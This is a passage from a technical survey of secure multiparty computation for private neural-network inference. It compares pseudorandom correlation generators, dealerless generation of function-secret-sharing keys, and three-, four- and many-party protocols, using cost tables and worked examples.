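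Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators over Z/pᵏZ*, solve this by using Galois rings, larger number systems that contain the integers modulo 2ᵏ and have enough suitable points. Traffic grows only logarithmically with the number of OLEs, whereas in earlier methods it grew at least linearly. The construction can also generate the authenticated triples of SPDZ2k, and they find it significantly more efficient at this than schemes based on homomorphic encryption.

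*Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators for Any Finite Field* (2025) lists matrix triples among its applications. A generator for these would avoid the need for a separate triple for each scalar multiplication. But the methods are new, and a buyer should ask for measured times at the intended model's matrix sizes before relying on them.

A simpler correlation may suit fixed weights better. In a *vector OLE*, one party holds a secret number, the other holds a long random vector, and they get shares of the product. The secret number can be a weight, and the vector can hold the masks for the activations that weight will multiply over many queries. Boyle and colleagues describe a version that reuses one vector with several secret numbers, as a matrix product requires.

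Li, Liu and colleagues generate over 5 million vector OLE entries per second modulo a 64-bit prime. At that rate, preparing the example layer would take about 15 seconds per query, and preparing all the weight matrices of BERT-base would take 36 minutes. Systems based on homomorphic encryption answer the entire query in a few minutes, so the generator would suit only servers with long idle periods.

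### Parameters that did not last

Generators for single-bit triples, which comparisons use, have had the worst security record. Ring-LPN in its usual form needs a large field because small ones don't have enough points. Designers extended it to small fields by using polynomials in several variables, under an assumption called *quasi-abelian syndrome decoding*. FOLEAGE, a 2024 protocol, used this approach to make bit triples for several parties.

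Bouillaguet, Delaplace and colleagues broke parameters from three papers, including FOLEAGE, in *Practical cryptanalysis of pseudorandom correlation generators based on quasi-Abelian syndrome decoding* (2025). Their program distinguishes FOLEAGE's output from random values with an advantage of 60% after a few hours, and they warn that this allows real attacks on the privacy of computations that use the triples. In *A correlation duet* (June 2026), Joux presented an attack that is about 1,000 times faster and also works on vectors with more non-zero entries. Joux concludes that the parameters of several proposals must be entirely revisited.

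These attacks exploit small number systems. The parameter sets they broke include one from Li, Xing and colleagues, who respond that their construction stays safe with ring-LPN or with larger fields. *Pseudorandom Correlation Generators for Multiparty Beaver Triples over F₂* (Miao, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) avoids the quasi-abelian assumption and builds bit triples from more familiar forms of LPN.

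The assumption behind silent OT has held up much better. *AGB 2.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves an attack on vectors with exactly one non-zero entry per block, the kind most generators use. The attack lowers the security of published parameters by up to 6 bits and leaves one set 7 bits short of the 128-bit target. Breaking that set would still take about 2¹²¹ steps, and designers can restore the margin by adding blocks. But anyone who deploys a PCG should expect to update its parameters, and data that must stay secret for decades need a generous margin from the start.

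*Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Ring-LWR* (Hasler, Reisert and Küsters, 2025) relies instead on a lattice problem closely related to the one behind homomorphic encryption. Its *pseudorandom correlation function* also eases the memory problem by computing any single item on demand, whereas a PCG expands a whole batch at once and the parties have to store whatever they do not use immediately. Hasler and Reisert (2025) built a pseudorandom correlation function for Beaver triples from a form of LPN with a sparse matrix, and it runs 3.2 to 28 times faster than the previous best.

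A malicious sender can also attack the set-up by corrupting one of the two messages in an OT. This lets it guess a bit of a position in e and cause a selective failure, in which the protocol fails only if the guess is wrong. Boyle and colleagues' second paper adds a check with little overhead that limits the sender to such guesses, and assumes that LPN stays hard even if the sender learns a little about e from them.

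The PCGs described here expand seeds into OTs, OLEs and triples, but not into fresh DPF keys for new masks. This is the largest gap, because function keys make up most of a dealer's material for a transformer. In 2019, the only known way to produce arbitrary correlations used indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that Boyle and colleagues did not consider practical. Two parties who want to compare numbers with function keys therefore have to generate each pair of keys together.

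## Generating function keys without a dealer

Two parties can generate function keys without a dealer or a trusted chip. But at the bit widths neural networks use, this takes much more work than comparing the numbers with oblivious transfer (OT). The parties must exchange messages for every level of a key's tree and expand the entire tree, which doubles in size with each extra bit of input. Peng and colleagues' estimates for one ResNet-18 query range from six minutes to six hours, compared with less than a minute for a dealer.

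### Why the keys are hard to make jointly

Unlike a Beaver triple, a function key does not split neatly into local products and cross terms. Its hidden point α is usually the mask on a secret value, so neither party must learn it. Each party draws a random share of the mask, and α exists only as the sum of the two shares.

To compute the correction word for a level, the parties need the XOR of their two seeds for the child just off the path to α. Each party knows its own seed for every node, but neither knows which node that is. Silent OT avoids this problem because the receiver chooses the positions of its own 1s.

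The parties could run the dealer's algorithm inside a general-purpose secure computation. *Scaling ORAM for Secure Computation* (Doerner and shelat, 2017) counts four runs of the AES cipher per level, each with just under 5,000 gates that require communication. Keys for a 32-bit input have 32 levels, so generating them takes 128 runs and up to 640,000 gates. At 32 bytes per gate, the usual figure for garbled circuits, the parties would exchange about 20 MB to make two keys of 540 bytes each.

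### Adding up a whole level

Doerner and shelat can avoid running AES inside the secure computation because the parties hold identical seeds at every node off the path. Anything the parties compute from these seeds cancels when they XOR their results.

Each party expands every node on the current level and XORs all the left children into one total and all the right children into another. XORing the two parties' left totals would leave only the difference between their values for the on-path node's left child, and the same holds for the right. The parties therefore hold XOR shares of both differences without knowing where the path runs.

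The earlier example of a correction word had 4-bit seeds and a path that turned left. The table adds a second node, which is off the path and has the same seed for both parties.

| | First party | Second party | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left child, on-path node | 1010 | 0011 | 1001 |
| Left child, other node | 0101 | 0101 | 0000 |
| Left total | 1111 | 0110 | 1001 |
| Right child, on-path node | 0110 | 1101 | 1011 |
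| Right child, other node | 1110 | 1110 | 0000 |
| Right total | 1000 | 0011 | 1011 |

The path turns left, so the correction word is the difference on the right, 1011, as before. The parties have to select it without learning the direction, which they hold as an XOR-shared bit: 0 for left and 1 for right. If L and R are the two differences, the correction word is

R ⊕ direction · (L ⊕ R).

This is the product of a shared bit and a shared string, and each of its two cross terms takes one OT. The parties open the result and apply it as they would a dealer's correction word. The two correction bits for the level need no OT, because the parties can compute shares of them locally.

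The other difference, 1001, must stay hidden. If a party knew this difference, it could guess which node is on the path, work out the other party's seed there, and check the guess against the next correction word. Repeating this would reveal the mask α.

### How the work grows with the width

The parties cannot expand a level until they have corrected the one above it, so the number of rounds grows with the number of bits. They can generate many keys in the same rounds.

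The computation grows much faster. A dealer, like KORD's chips, knows α and follows a single path, so the dealer's work is proportional to the width. Two parties who don't know the path have to expand every path. The table shows the work for one distributed point function (DPF) key, counting two AES operations per expanded node and 16 bytes per seed.

| Input width | Leaves | AES operations per party | Memory for the last level |
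|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 510 | 4 KB |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 8,190 | 66 KB |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 131,070 | 1 MB |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 8.6 billion | 69 GB |

Doerner and shelat's system, Floram, lets two parties read and write entries of a shared array at secret positions. To use a key, each party must evaluate it at every position anyway, so expanding the whole tree adds little work. Doerner and shelat found that local work became a significant burden only when the array held hundreds of megabytes.

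A lookup table in a neural network also requires the parties to evaluate a key at every position. For a comparison, each party evaluates its key at only one point, which uses a single path through the tree, so expanding the rest of the tree is wasted work. The waste is small for truncation by 12 bits, where the key compares only the low 12 bits, but prohibitive for a ReLU on 32-bit numbers.

### Fixing the difference between the seeds

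Floram's method takes two rounds per level, one to select the correction word and one to open it. *Half-Tree* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removes the selection round for every level except the last.

In an ordinary tree, the difference between the parties' seeds on the path is a new random string at each level, and the parties cannot prepare the selection before they have computed it. Guo and colleagues keep this difference equal to one secret string Δ all the way down. A node with seed s has the left child H(s) and the right child H(s) ⊕ s, where H is a hash function. If the parties' seeds at the on-path node are s₀ and s₁, the correction word is

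H(s₀) ⊕ H(s₁) if the path turns right, and

H(s₀) ⊕ H(s₁) ⊕ Δ if it turns left.

To see why, suppose the path turns right. The left children differ by H(s₀) ⊕ H(s₁), and the correction removes this difference. The right children differ by the same amount XORed with s₀ ⊕ s₁ = Δ, so after the correction they differ by Δ.

The parties get shares of H(s₀) ⊕ H(s₁) by adding up the level as before. The only other term in the correction word is either Δ or zero. Since Δ does not depend on the tree, the parties can use OT to prepare shares of this term for all levels at once, in two rounds. Each level then takes one round to open the correction word.

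This halves the number of rounds for both DPF keys and distributed comparison function (DCF) keys. It cuts communication by a factor of about three for DPF keys and two to three for DCF keys. Computation falls by a factor of only 1.33 for DPF keys and 1.6 for DCF keys, because the parties still expand the whole tree. The fixed difference also requires a stronger assumption about the hash function, which Guo and colleagues justify by treating AES with a fixed key as a random permutation.

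### Keys for additive shares

Both methods take the hidden point α as XOR-shared bits, while neural network protocols use additive shares. Xing and colleagues designed a protocol that accepts additive shares of α and the output value β. The parties first convert the shares of α into bits, which requires passing a carry from each bit to the next. This is one reason their protocol takes many more rounds than Floram's.

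The output correction is also difficult to compute. Up to sign, it is β minus the difference between the numbers that the parties derive from their seeds at leaf α. The sign depends on which party has control bit 1 at that leaf, which neither party knows.

To find out which party has the 1 at α, each party adds up its control bits over all the leaves. The bits agree everywhere except at α, so the two totals differ by one, and the party with the larger total has the 1. The parties can compare the totals using only the last two bits of each, because the larger total is always one more than the smaller modulo 4. The comparison takes one secure AND.

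DCF keys also need a value correction at every level, and the parties have to determine its sign in the same way. Xing and colleagues save one selection per level. Each party can locally add the numbers on both sides, so once the parties have selected shares for one side, they subtract them from the sum to get shares for the other.

A comparison with an arbitrary threshold requires two DCF keys because adding the mask can make the threshold wrap around. Suppose the parties test whether x is below 20, with a mask of 250 and arithmetic modulo 256. The masked threshold, 270, wraps to 14. For x = 5, the parties open 255, which is above 14 although 5 is below 20. The correct test is whether the opened number is at least 250 or below 14. A dealer who knows the mask can see the wrap immediately, but two parties without a dealer have to detect it with a separate secure comparison during key generation.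 The ReLU protocol described earlier avoids this and needs only one DCF key, because its threshold is the lower part of the mask itself.

These protocols protect only against semi-honest parties. Xing and colleagues leave protection against malicious ones to future work.

### Seconds per key

Xing and colleagues measured key generation using one thread per party. Their local network had a bandwidth of 10 Gbit/s and a round-trip time of 0.05 milliseconds, and their wide-area network had 40 Mbit/s and 20 milliseconds.

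| Key | Width | Local network (s) | Wide-area network (s) | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPF | 8 bits | 0.050 | 1.288 | 46 KB |
| DPF | 16 bits | 0.092 | 2.450 | 80 KB |
| DPF | 18 bits | 0.124 | 2.780 | 88 KB |
| DCF | 8 bits | 0.085 | 2.417 | 145 KB |
| DCF | 16 bits | 0.180 | 4.625 | 277 KB |
| DCF | 18 bits | 0.280 | 5.247 | 310 KB |

Peng and colleagues reran the published code at 16 bits and got the same traffic, 79.6 KB per party for a DPF key and 276.8 KB for a DCF key. A 16-bit DCF key is about 310 bytes, so each party's traffic is nearly 900 times the size of the key.

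Most of the 5.2 seconds it takes to generate an 18-bit DCF key on the wide-area network is spent waiting for messages. Sending the data takes only 0.06 seconds at 40 Mbit/s, but the protocol needs 295 rounds by Xing and colleagues' formula. A batch of keys could share these rounds, so this delay need not grow in proportion to the number of keys.

The keys are fast to use once they have been generated. Evaluating an 18-bit DCF key takes under 4 microseconds, and a 16-bit comparison takes one online round. Xing and colleagues apply the method to combining biometric scores to decide whether to admit a user. With 16-bit numbers and lookup tables, the decision takes 0.37 seconds over the wide-area network, but generating its keys takes 66 seconds. The system therefore needs enough time between logins to prepare keys, which it would not have with a queue of users.

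Xing and colleagues describe their code as a proof-of-concept prototype, and it does not yet connect directly to the compiler they would need to run a complete neural network. The code uses 16-bit numbers by default, and Peng and colleagues found that it crashes above 18 bits.

### Six minutes or six hours for one image

Peng and colleagues therefore had to estimate how long key generation would take for a whole network. They used the ResNet-18 query described earlier, with 32-bit numbers and 6,726,608 trees. A dealer's material for this query comes to 4.47 GB for both parties and takes 54.3 seconds to generate and send over a 1 Gbit/s link.

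Two estimates for the protocol without a dealer cover 5,019,112 DCF keys of 32 bits and leave out other work, such as the Beaver triples for the convolutions. One uses Xing and colleagues' formula for the traffic, and the other extends the measured traffic to 32 bits. The table adds a third, derived from Xing and colleagues' formula for a complete comparison.

| Basis of the estimate | Traffic per DCF key | Total traffic | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
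|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for a DCF key | 9.1 KB | 45 GB | 363.6 s |
| Formula for a comparison | 91 KB | 457 GB | about 3,650 s |
| Extrapolated measurements | 541 KB | 2.7 TB | 21,720 s |

The lowest estimate is not credible. At 16 bits, its formulas give 4.5 KB per DCF key and 4.7 KB per DPF key, although making a DCF key involves all the main steps of making a DPF key and more. In the measurements, a DCF key takes 3.5 times as much traffic as a DPF key. The formulas for DCF keys and comparisons also contradict each other. A comparison consists of two DCF keys and three smaller steps, but subtracting those steps from the comparison formula leaves ten times as much traffic per 32-bit DCF key as the DCF formula gives. Either the DCF formula is missing two terms or the comparison formula has two extra terms.

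The highest estimate reflects an inefficient program more than the protocol. A private 8-bit lookup table uses 256 DPF keys, and Peng and colleagues counted 38,659 messages for it. That is 151 messages per key, almost the same as the 154 for a single comparable key, so the program evidently generates the keys one after another.

The program probably also wastes OTs. Programs often generate OTs in batches of 128, and each batch takes 2,048 bytes with ordinary OT extension. Each extra bit adds 4,168 bytes of measured traffic for a DPF key, or about two batches, and 16,501 bytes for a DCF key, or about eight. If the program starts new batches for the few OTs needed at each level, generating many keys together would avoid most of this traffic.

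The estimates also treat every DCF key as a 32-bit key, although Peng and colleagues report that the actual trees have 10 to 32 levels. The dealer's material averages 332 bytes per party for each tree, about half the size of a 32-bit DCF key.

An efficient program could send much less. With silent OT, each level takes about 32 bytes for the two cross terms and about 33 to open the correction word. The parties would therefore exchange about 2 KB for a 32-bit DPF key, only twice what a dealer sends. A DCF key would require more communication because of its value corrections.

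All three estimates leave out the tree expansion, which better code would not remove. A 32-bit DCF tree takes about 17 billion AES operations per party. A processor core performing a billion per second would need 17 seconds for one key and more than six months for a million. More cores or a GPU would shorten this, but each extra bit doubles the time. Peng and colleagues do not consider full expansion unavoidable, so a different protocol might still solve the problem.

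### Keys from a single message

*Non-Interactive Distributed Point Functions*, by Boyle, Devadas and Servan-Schreiber, reduces the interaction to one message from each party. Each party publishes a public key that encodes its share of the hidden point and the output value. Either party can then combine the other's public key with its own secret to derive a DPF key. The parties do not have to be online at the same time, and each can use the same published message with several partners.

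The parties can send the masked input along with the public key, so testing whether a secret number equals a public one takes a single round, including key generation. The construction works under any of several standard public-key assumptions. The only earlier way to do this used much heavier cryptography.

For N possible inputs, the public key's size grows as N²ᐟ³ and the evaluation time as N⁵ᐟ³. Ignoring constant factors, an 8-bit input requires a key of about 40 elements and 10,000 steps. A 32-bit input requires 2.6 million elements and 10¹⁶ steps, far more than expanding the tree requires. So the method may help with small tables but not with wide comparisons.

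Boyle and colleagues also mention a 2022 construction that takes five rounds regardless of the width. Peng and colleagues consider this type of DPF impractical or too inefficient for neural network inference.

### Whether to use function keys at all

Function keys save online rounds, but two parties without a dealer have to generate the keys themselves. When key generation is included, conventional comparisons need much less communication than comparisons that use function keys.

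Peng and colleagues measured both approaches. Preparing one 16-bit comparison with Xing and colleagues' code takes 545,272 bytes per party. MP-SPDZ, which makes ordinary correlated randomness for comparisons, takes 7,393 bytes, or 1,535 if it prepares many comparisons together. These figures are 74 and 355 times smaller, even though MP-SPDZ was working with 64-bit numbers. The batched figure is fairer for a neural network, which makes thousands of comparisons at once, though batching would also make preparing function keys more efficient.

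Preparing five million comparisons at 1,535 bytes each would require sending 7.7 GB, which would take 62 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, only slightly longer than the dealer takes to generate and deliver its keys. CrypTFlow2's OT-based ReLU uses even less data, at 412 bytes for a 32-bit number including the online phase. Even an efficient program would exchange about 2 KB to generate a 32-bit DPF key, so better code alone would not make function keys competitive for comparisons.

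Conventional comparisons take longer online. Xing and colleagues found that, excluding key generation, the basic operations they tested ran 2 to 12 times faster than in MP-SPDZ on the wide-area network, with up to 30 times less communication.

Function keys save little online time compared with the time it takes to generate them. With function keys, ResNet-18 takes 66 online rounds. If a conventional protocol needed seven rounds for each of these, the additional 396 rounds would take about 40 seconds with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. On such a link, at 40 Mbit/s, Peng and colleagues estimate that generating the function keys would take at least 2.5 hours. Preparing the conventional comparisons would take about 26 minutes.

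Without a dealer, OT is therefore the better choice for comparisons unless the parties have long idle periods, short numbers and a strict limit on online delay. Function keys are better suited to large lookup tables. Looking up a secret position with OT requires one party to send the entire masked table, which takes 512 bytes for 256 entries of 16 bits but 131 KB for 65,536. A DPF key for the larger table takes 80 KB even with the existing code, and the parties have to evaluate it at every entry anyway.

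## Adding a third or fourth computing party

A third computing party can replace both the dealer and the public-key cryptography. Each party holds two of the three shares of every value, and sends one number to multiply two secret numbers or to compute a dot product of any length. But all three parties must be online for every query, and any two of them together can read all the data.

### Two of three shares each

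In *replicated secret sharing*, the owner of a secret x splits it into three random-looking shares that add up to x. The first party gets x₀ and x₁, the second gets x₁ and x₂, and the third gets x₂ and x₀. Each party is missing one share, so it learns nothing about x on its own, but any two parties together have all three shares and can recover x.

The product of x and y has nine terms, one for each pairing of a share of x with a share of y. For every term, some party holds both factors. The first party computes x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, the second x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and the third x₂y₂ + x₂y₀ + x₀y₂. The three parties can therefore compute the cross terms locally, whereas two parties would need triples or public-key cryptography.

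Each party now has one share of the product but needs two for the next multiplication, so each sends its share to a neighbour. The neighbour knows some of the numbers that went into the share and could infer something about the others. To prevent this, each party first adds a random share of zero to its share of the product. At set-up, each pair of parties agrees on a seed that the third party does not have. For every product, each party expands its two seeds into two numbers and subtracts one from the other to get its share of zero. Each number is added once and subtracted once across the three parties, so the three shares sum to zero.

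*PraxiMLP* (2025), a framework for small networks, distributes its seeds in this way, but its security guarantee is weaker than the standard one. It shares real numbers and requires only that an attacker cannot narrow a secret down to a range small enough to search.

The table multiplies x = 7 by y = 11, modulo 256. The three seeds produce 40, 90 and 10.

| | First party | Second party | Third party |
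|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 100 and 30 | 30 and 133 | 133 and 100 |
| Shares of 11 | 50 and 200 | 200 and 17 | 17 and 50 |
| Sum of its three terms | 132 | 86 | 115 |
| Share of zero | 40 − 90 = 206 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 10 − 40 = 226 |
| New share, which it sends on | 82 | 166 | 85 |
| Share it receives | 166 | 85 | 82 |

The new shares 82, 166 and 85 add up to 333, which is 77 modulo 256.

With 64-bit numbers, the parties send 24 bytes in total, compared with 40 for distributing and using a Beaver triple from a dealer. They also don't need to store any material in advance except the seeds. For a dot product, each party adds up its local terms, then masks and sends the total. In the earlier BERT-base example, each party sends 98,304 numbers, or 0.79 MB, for the layer. The total of 2.4 MB is the same as with a dealer's matrix triple, but the parties do not have to open masked weights first.

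### Truncation and comparison

Truncation works much as it does with a dealer, except that the parties make the mask themselves. In the four-party protocol of Dalskov and colleagues, two parties know the mask r and the other two see x + r. Each pair truncates the number it knows and secret-shares the result among all four parties, who then subtract the truncated r from the truncated x + r.

This takes twelve numbers, eight of which only correct sums that wrapped around. Many systems skip the correction, so truncation occasionally fails. Dalskov and colleagues found that the chance of failure reached 2⁻²⁰ per truncation when they trained a two-layer network with 64-bit numbers. One pass over the training data involved more than nine million truncations, so several could fail. Using 88-bit numbers instead made failures rare enough and cut traffic by 30%, but doubled the running time.

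To compare values, the parties first treat the bits of each share as secret-shared, which requires no communication because two parties already know each share in full. They then add the three shares in a binary circuit and read the top bit of the sum. According to *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which presents a three-party system for transformers, such circuits take about three AND gates per bit. With replicated shares of single bits, each semi-honest party sends one bit per AND gate. Each party therefore sends about 24 bytes for a 64-bit comparison, far less than with oblivious transfer, but the comparison still takes several rounds.

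### A dealer, a helper or a computing party

Papers use "three-party" for protocols in which the third machine has different roles. It may be a dealer, which hands out random values and leaves before the input arrives, or a full computing party, which holds shares of the data and does the same work as the other two.

In SecureNN (2019), two servers hold the shares, and a helper that holds none deals their triples and takes part in every comparison. The servers turn a comparison into a list of numbers that contains a zero only if the answer is yes. They multiply the entries by random numbers, shuffle them and send their shares of the list to the helper, which checks for a zero and returns shares of the answer. The servers also use a secret random bit to choose whether to test the comparison or its opposite, so the helper learns nothing from the answer.

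| | Dealer | Online helper | Computing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | No data | Masked and shuffled intermediate values | Two of three shares of every value |
| When it must be available | Before the query | Throughout the query | Throughout the query |
| What it learns alone, if semi-honest | Nothing, unless it can read the servers' traffic | Nothing | Nothing |
| What it learns with one other machine | Everything, with either server | Everything, with either server | Everything, with either of the others |

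Whether the third party is a dealer or a computing party, three pairs of parties could collude to read private data. Two computing parties can read an input as soon as the client has shared it, and stored weights at any time. A dealer and a server can read either only after the servers have opened masked values.

If a dealer fails, the servers can continue until they use up the correlated randomness it has already supplied, whereas the loss of a helper or computing party stops the query.

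### From image classifiers to transformers

ABY3 (2018) combined replicated arithmetic with binary circuits for comparisons, and many later systems build on it. Falcon (2021) added practical protection against one malicious party and ran image classifiers such as VGG16. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Falcon took 92 seconds and 1,032 rounds to classify 128 small images with AlexNet.

PUMA (2023) applied semi-honest replicated sharing to transformers. It takes about 44 seconds to process a 128-token query with BERT-base on a fast local network, and about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. Ditto (2024) reduces the BERT-base time to 31 seconds by using lower precision, but the model owner has to retrain the model. Neither system prepares function keys or other bulky material, so these times include all of the computation.

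Both depend on a fast network. With 400 Mbit/s and a latency of 40 milliseconds, PUMA takes 444 seconds and Ditto 304.

### Taking turns as the dealer

Mosformer uses function keys to save rounds but has no outside dealer. Each party in turn makes keys for the other two. The party that makes a key knows its mask and could remove it, so only the other two see the masked value. This adds no collusion risk, because any two parties that collude can read the data anyway.

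The two receivers have to check the keys, and for that they evaluate each key at every possible input. With 32-bit inputs this would take far too long, so Cheng and colleagues replace one wide comparison with many small tests. To find out whether x is less than y, the parties compute for each bit position i

cᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ + 1 + the number of higher positions where x and y differ.

The result for a bit position is 0 only if x has a 0 and y has a 1 there and all higher bits agree. For 3 and 5, which are 0011 and 0101, the list is 1, 0, 3, 3. For 7 and 5 it is 1, 1, 2, 2, with no zero, so 7 is not less than 5. The entries are so small that each test for zero needs a distributed point function (DPF) key with only 62 possible inputs, even for 32-bit numbers.

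The receivers check every key before the client's input arrives. They first run the verifiable function-sharing test mentioned earlier, which shows that the keys are non-zero at one point at most. They then expand the keys into a shared list v, which should contain a 1 at the mask α and 0 everywhere else, and open two numbers:

- the sum of all entries vⱼ, which must be 1
- α minus the sum of all j · vⱼ, which must be 0

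Suppose a cheating party makes a key for point 6 but shares the mask as 5. The second number is then 5 − 6 = −1, and the receivers stop. They also recompute the other prepared values from their shares of the mask and compare them with what they received. A failed check reveals nothing about the client's data, because the parties do not have any of it yet.

The disadvantage is the amount of key material. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, the keys for one 32-bit comparison between two parties take about 5 KB, roughly ten times the size of a single DPF key for a 32-bit input. The table shows the effect on a 128-token BERT-base query.

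| System | Network | Before the input (s) | After the input (s) | Total traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 5 Gbit/s | 0 | 44.0 | 10.6 |
| Ditto | 5 Gbit/s | 0 | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| Mosformer, semi-honest | 5 Gbit/s | 63.8 | 10.9 | 41.6 |
| Mosformer, malicious | 5 Gbit/s | 109.5 | 25.6 | 72.0 |
| BumbleBee (two parties) | 1 Gbit/s | 0 | 184.9 | 6.4 |
| Mosformer, semi-honest | 1 Gbit/s | 323.3 | 20.1 | 41.6 |
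| Mosformer, malicious | 1 Gbit/s | 547.7 | 59.5 | 72.0 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the online times, in which Mosformer is faster than every other system in the table, even with protection against a malicious party. But when preparation time is included, the semi-honest version takes longer than PUMA. On the slower network, it also takes longer than BumbleBee, which needs no third party. Better code could narrow the gap, since Mosformer ran everything except matrix multiplication on a single thread. The PUMA and Ditto figures come from the original papers, so they were measured on different machines.

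### A fourth party

With four parties, the owner splits a secret into four shares and gives each party three of them. The protocol still tolerates only one corrupt party, because any two together hold all four shares. But at least two parties can compute each message, so one sends it and the other sends a short fingerprint of it, which lets the recipient detect a false value. For a multiplication or dot product, the parties send six numbers in total, compared with three for semi-honest replicated sharing among three parties.

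Dalskov and colleagues measured the effect on three image classifiers.

| Network | Three parties, semi-honest | Four parties, one malicious | Three parties, one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.6 s, 0.8 GB | 0.9 s, 1.5 GB | 13.4 s, 8.5 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 s, 3.8 GB | 7.8 s, 5.7 GB | 82.5 s, 47.0 GB |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.6 s, 4.6 GB | 5.2 s, 7.2 GB | 84.1 s, 55.4 GB |

Adding a fourth party increases the running time by 44 to 66%, whereas protecting three parties with these protocols makes the computation 18 to 23 times slower. The four-party times were measured before Brüggemann and Schneider broke the protocol's delayed checks, but their repair for the version that stops when it detects cheating adds overhead that does not grow with the size of the network.

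On a local network, three semi-honest parties were about 70 times as fast as two-party CrypTFlow2 for SqueezeNet and about 120 times as fast for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the machines differed and Dalskov and colleagues adapted code for quantised networks, which store numbers with less precision.

A fourth party also helps if a machine breaks down. Suppose the party that holds x₁, x₂ and x₃ disappears. The others still have all four shares between them, and x₀ and x₃ can be added to get a single share x′. Without sending any messages, the remaining parties then hold an ordinary three-party sharing of x₁, x₂ and x′, with two shares each.

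### From three parties to sixty-three

Replicated sharing becomes unwieldy in larger groups because the number of shares grows exponentially when the protocol must tolerate a fixed fraction of corrupt parties. *Shamir secret sharing* gives each party just one number. The owner of x draws a random polynomial of degree t whose value at 0 is x, and party i gets its value at i. Any t shares reveal nothing about x, while any t + 1 determine the polynomial and therefore x.

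If the parties multiply their shares of x and y, the results lie on a polynomial of degree 2t whose value at 0 is xy. The parties have to reduce the degree to t, or it would double with every multiplication. To do this, they prepare a random number r, shared once with degree t and once with degree 2t. They add their degree-2t shares of r to their products and send the sums to one party, which reconstructs xy + r and announces it. Each party then subtracts its degree-t share of r to get a degree-t share of xy.

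The table shows this for three parties with t = 1, x = 7, y = 11 and r = 20, modulo 101.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7, from 7 + 3z | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Share of 11, from 11 + 2z | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Product of the shares | 29 | 94 | 70 |
| Share of r, from 20 + z + 4z² | 25 | 38 | 59 |
| Sum, which it sends | 54 | 31 | 28 |
| Share of r, from 20 + 5z | 25 | 30 | 35 |
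| 97 minus that share | 72 | 67 | 62 |

The reconstructing party computes 3 × 54 − 3 × 31 + 28 = 97, which is 77 + 20. The numbers in the last row lie on a line that passes through 77 at z = 0.

*Scalable Multi-Party Computation Protocols for Machine Learning in the Honest-Majority Setting* (Liu, Xie and Yu, 2024) uses this method for inference with 3 to 63 semi-honest parties. For each multiplication, each party sends about two numbers online and four in preparation. The protocols work modulo primes of the form 2ᵏ − 1, where the parties can use the top bits of the masked value and the mask to correct truncation errors caused by wraparound.

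With 63 parties, the protocol tolerates 31 corrupt ones. The published online times for a four-layer image classifier are inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.1 seconds on a local network and 4.6 seconds on a wide-area network, while the introduction gives 0.4 and 4.3 seconds. The introduction also gives preparation times of 2.4 seconds on the local network and 12.3 seconds on the wide-area network.

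More parties can make collusion less likely. With the 5% risk per operator assumed earlier, the chance that at least three of five turn dishonest is 0.12%, compared with 0.725% for at least two of three.

*Packed* sharing reduces traffic but tolerates fewer corrupt parties. One polynomial stores k secrets at k different points, so a single share carries k values. With 63 parties, a protocol that packs eight values tolerates 24 corrupt parties instead of 31. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) packs together weights from k filters of a convolutional layer and multiplies them by k copies of each input value. Inference can therefore benefit from packing even with a single image.

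This reduced total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 compared with the protocol of Liu and colleagues, but running time by a factor of at most 1.8. It also ran VGG16, where the older system ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that other researchers found a privacy leak in a one-round step of the older comparison protocol. The safe replacement takes six rounds for 61-bit numbers, so the older system's online times are too low.

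### Finding a third operator

Three computing parties are the best choice if three independent organisations can each keep a server running and fast links connect the servers. This setup suits a service with many clients. It is especially attractive if the weights are secret too, because three parties can multiply secret matrices without triples or encryption, and if the servers are too busy to prepare material in advance.

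If one operator controls two of the three machines, it holds all the shares and can read every input. A model owner could do this by running one server and controlling a second through a subsidiary. The client would then be safer with a two-party protocol, in which it keeps one of the two shares. Even an independent third party introduces a risk of collusion that a protocol between only the client and the model owner avoids.

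Some organisations may agree to supply random numbers in advance but refuse to hold shares of medical records or be responsible for a server that must never go down. A dealer is then the more realistic option. If nobody suitable will take either role, the client and the model owner have to use one of the slower two-party protocols.

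## When the computing parties may cheat

Most systems described so far protect data only from parties that follow the protocol. To guard against parties that deviate, designers attach a tag to every secret number, which makes any change to a share detectable. A trusted dealer can hand out these tags together with the masks. By one estimate, a BERT-base query then needs a little over twice the usual amount of material. Without a dealer, each tagged triple requires kilobytes of traffic, and tagged function keys are practical only for short numbers.

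### Two separate questions

In papers on dealer-based protocols, "malicious security" usually means security against malicious computing parties and does not cover a malicious dealer. Whether a protocol relies on a trusted dealer is therefore a separate question from whether it remains secure when the computing parties deviate from it, and protocols exist for all four combinations of answers.

| | Computing parties follow the protocol | Computing parties may cheat |
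|---|---|---|
| Trusted dealer | Sigma | Shark |
| No trusted dealer | BumbleBee | FANNG-MPC |

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) protects two-party inference against a cheating party but keeps the dealer. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) belongs in the same cell of the table, since it allows a majority of malicious computing parties but needs a semi-honest helper. Aaraj and colleagues object that such a helper contradicts the main premise of this setting, that "the parties do not need to trust anyone".

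They also found that earlier two-party frameworks for neural networks typically protected only against semi-honest parties. The exception, XONN, outlined a version secure against malicious parties but did not construct it, and XONN works only for networks with binary weights.

### A tag on every number

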